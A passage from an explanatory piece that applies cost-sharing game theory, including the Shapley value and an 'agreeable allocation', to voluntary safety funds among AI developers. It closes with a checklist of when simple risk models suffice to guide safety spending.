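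Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that using the Shapley value always keeps every firm in the group when costs and precautions are private. This is because a firm adds less cost to a larger group than to a smaller one, so joining becomes more attractive as the group grows.

The arrangement can collapse when firms can see each other's costs and precautions. If A leaves while B and C stay together, B and C will still secure themselves, because that costs them $16 million, compared with $19 million if they leave C unsecured. A can see that both are safe, so it stops checking their software and pays only $4 million. B could do the same if A stayed. To keep everyone in, the group could therefore charge A and B at most $4 million each, and C at most the $10 million it would lose alone. These charges total $18 million, $2 million less than the bill, so no way of dividing the bill keeps all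 three in. If A and B both leave, nobody pays to secure C, and A and B each pay $9 million.

AI developers publish some of their safeguards and hide others. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan find that releasing more information cannot stabilize an arrangement that is already unstable when some is public. Publishing audit results could therefore weaken a voluntary fund, although it would help outsiders enforce a standard. Compulsory contributions would avoid this conflict.

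The Shapley value is also hard to compute in this game. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that no algorithm can compute it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of firms, unless P = NP, which is an open question in computer science. This hardly matters for a handful of leading developers, but it could matter for the networks of companies that build on their models. The largest network of food companies in the same study had 1,092 members.

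The calculation is easy if every firm would secure itself even when acting alone. Each firm then pays for its own security, plus half of what it saves by not checking its partners, minus half of what its partners save by not checking it. If C's expected loss were $30 million instead of $10 million, C would pay $9 million because it has more to lose, and A and B would pay $5.5 million each.

Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan also propose an easier rule, the agreeable allocation, which needs payments only between direct partners. It averages over only the joining orders in which each firm already finds security worthwhile when it joins. In the original example, C always joins last and pays just $2 million, while A and B pay $9 million each. All three prefer this to acting alone, but C, which has the least to lose and the most expensive problem, has nearly all its costs covered. Such an allocation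 rarely exists in densely connected groups. In simulations with invented costs, one existed in 57% of cases overall, but in at most 4% of cases for two groups of six firms that were all partners of one another.

If a catastrophe would harm everyone, a developer that leaves the arrangement stays exposed to the risk from C but also benefits from whatever the others spend on making C safer. That makes free-riding a serious problem for any voluntary fund to help the least careful developer.

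### When a simple model is good enough

A simple model is good enough to guide spending when most of these conditions hold:

- **The choice survives a change of rule.** The same use of effort comes out best whether failures overlap or not. If it doesn't, evidence about overlap may be worth buying first.
- **The gap is larger than the likely error.** Under the any-failure rule, a unit at B removes nearly four times as much risk as a unit at C, so the choice would survive an estimate of B's return that was twice too high.
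- **The budget is small compared with the problem.** Three units leave C far above B, but after 16 units the calculation needs repeating.
- **The funder can change course.** It pays in stages and checks incident records or test results before each new payment.

It is likely to mislead in these situations:

- **Developers will respond.** If the plan is worthwhile only when recipients keep their own safety budgets and rivals keep their speed, test it again with a third of the benefit removed.
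- **The important developer is out of reach.** A weakest-link model may point to a company that won't accept help and that no available law covers.
- **The harm needs two models.** If an attack that uses A's and C's models together is possible, blocking A's contribution alone lowers the total by 2.7 points, which no calculation based on individual risks would reveal.
- **The total is close to certain.** As in the superintelligence example, one developer's improvement then looks small by itself, so the funder should compare whole programmes instead of single units.
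- **The possible catastrophes differ in size.** The funder should then compare expected losses instead of probabilities.
- **The figures come from whoever wants the money.** A developer that hopes for help has a reason to exaggerate what a unit of effort would achieve.
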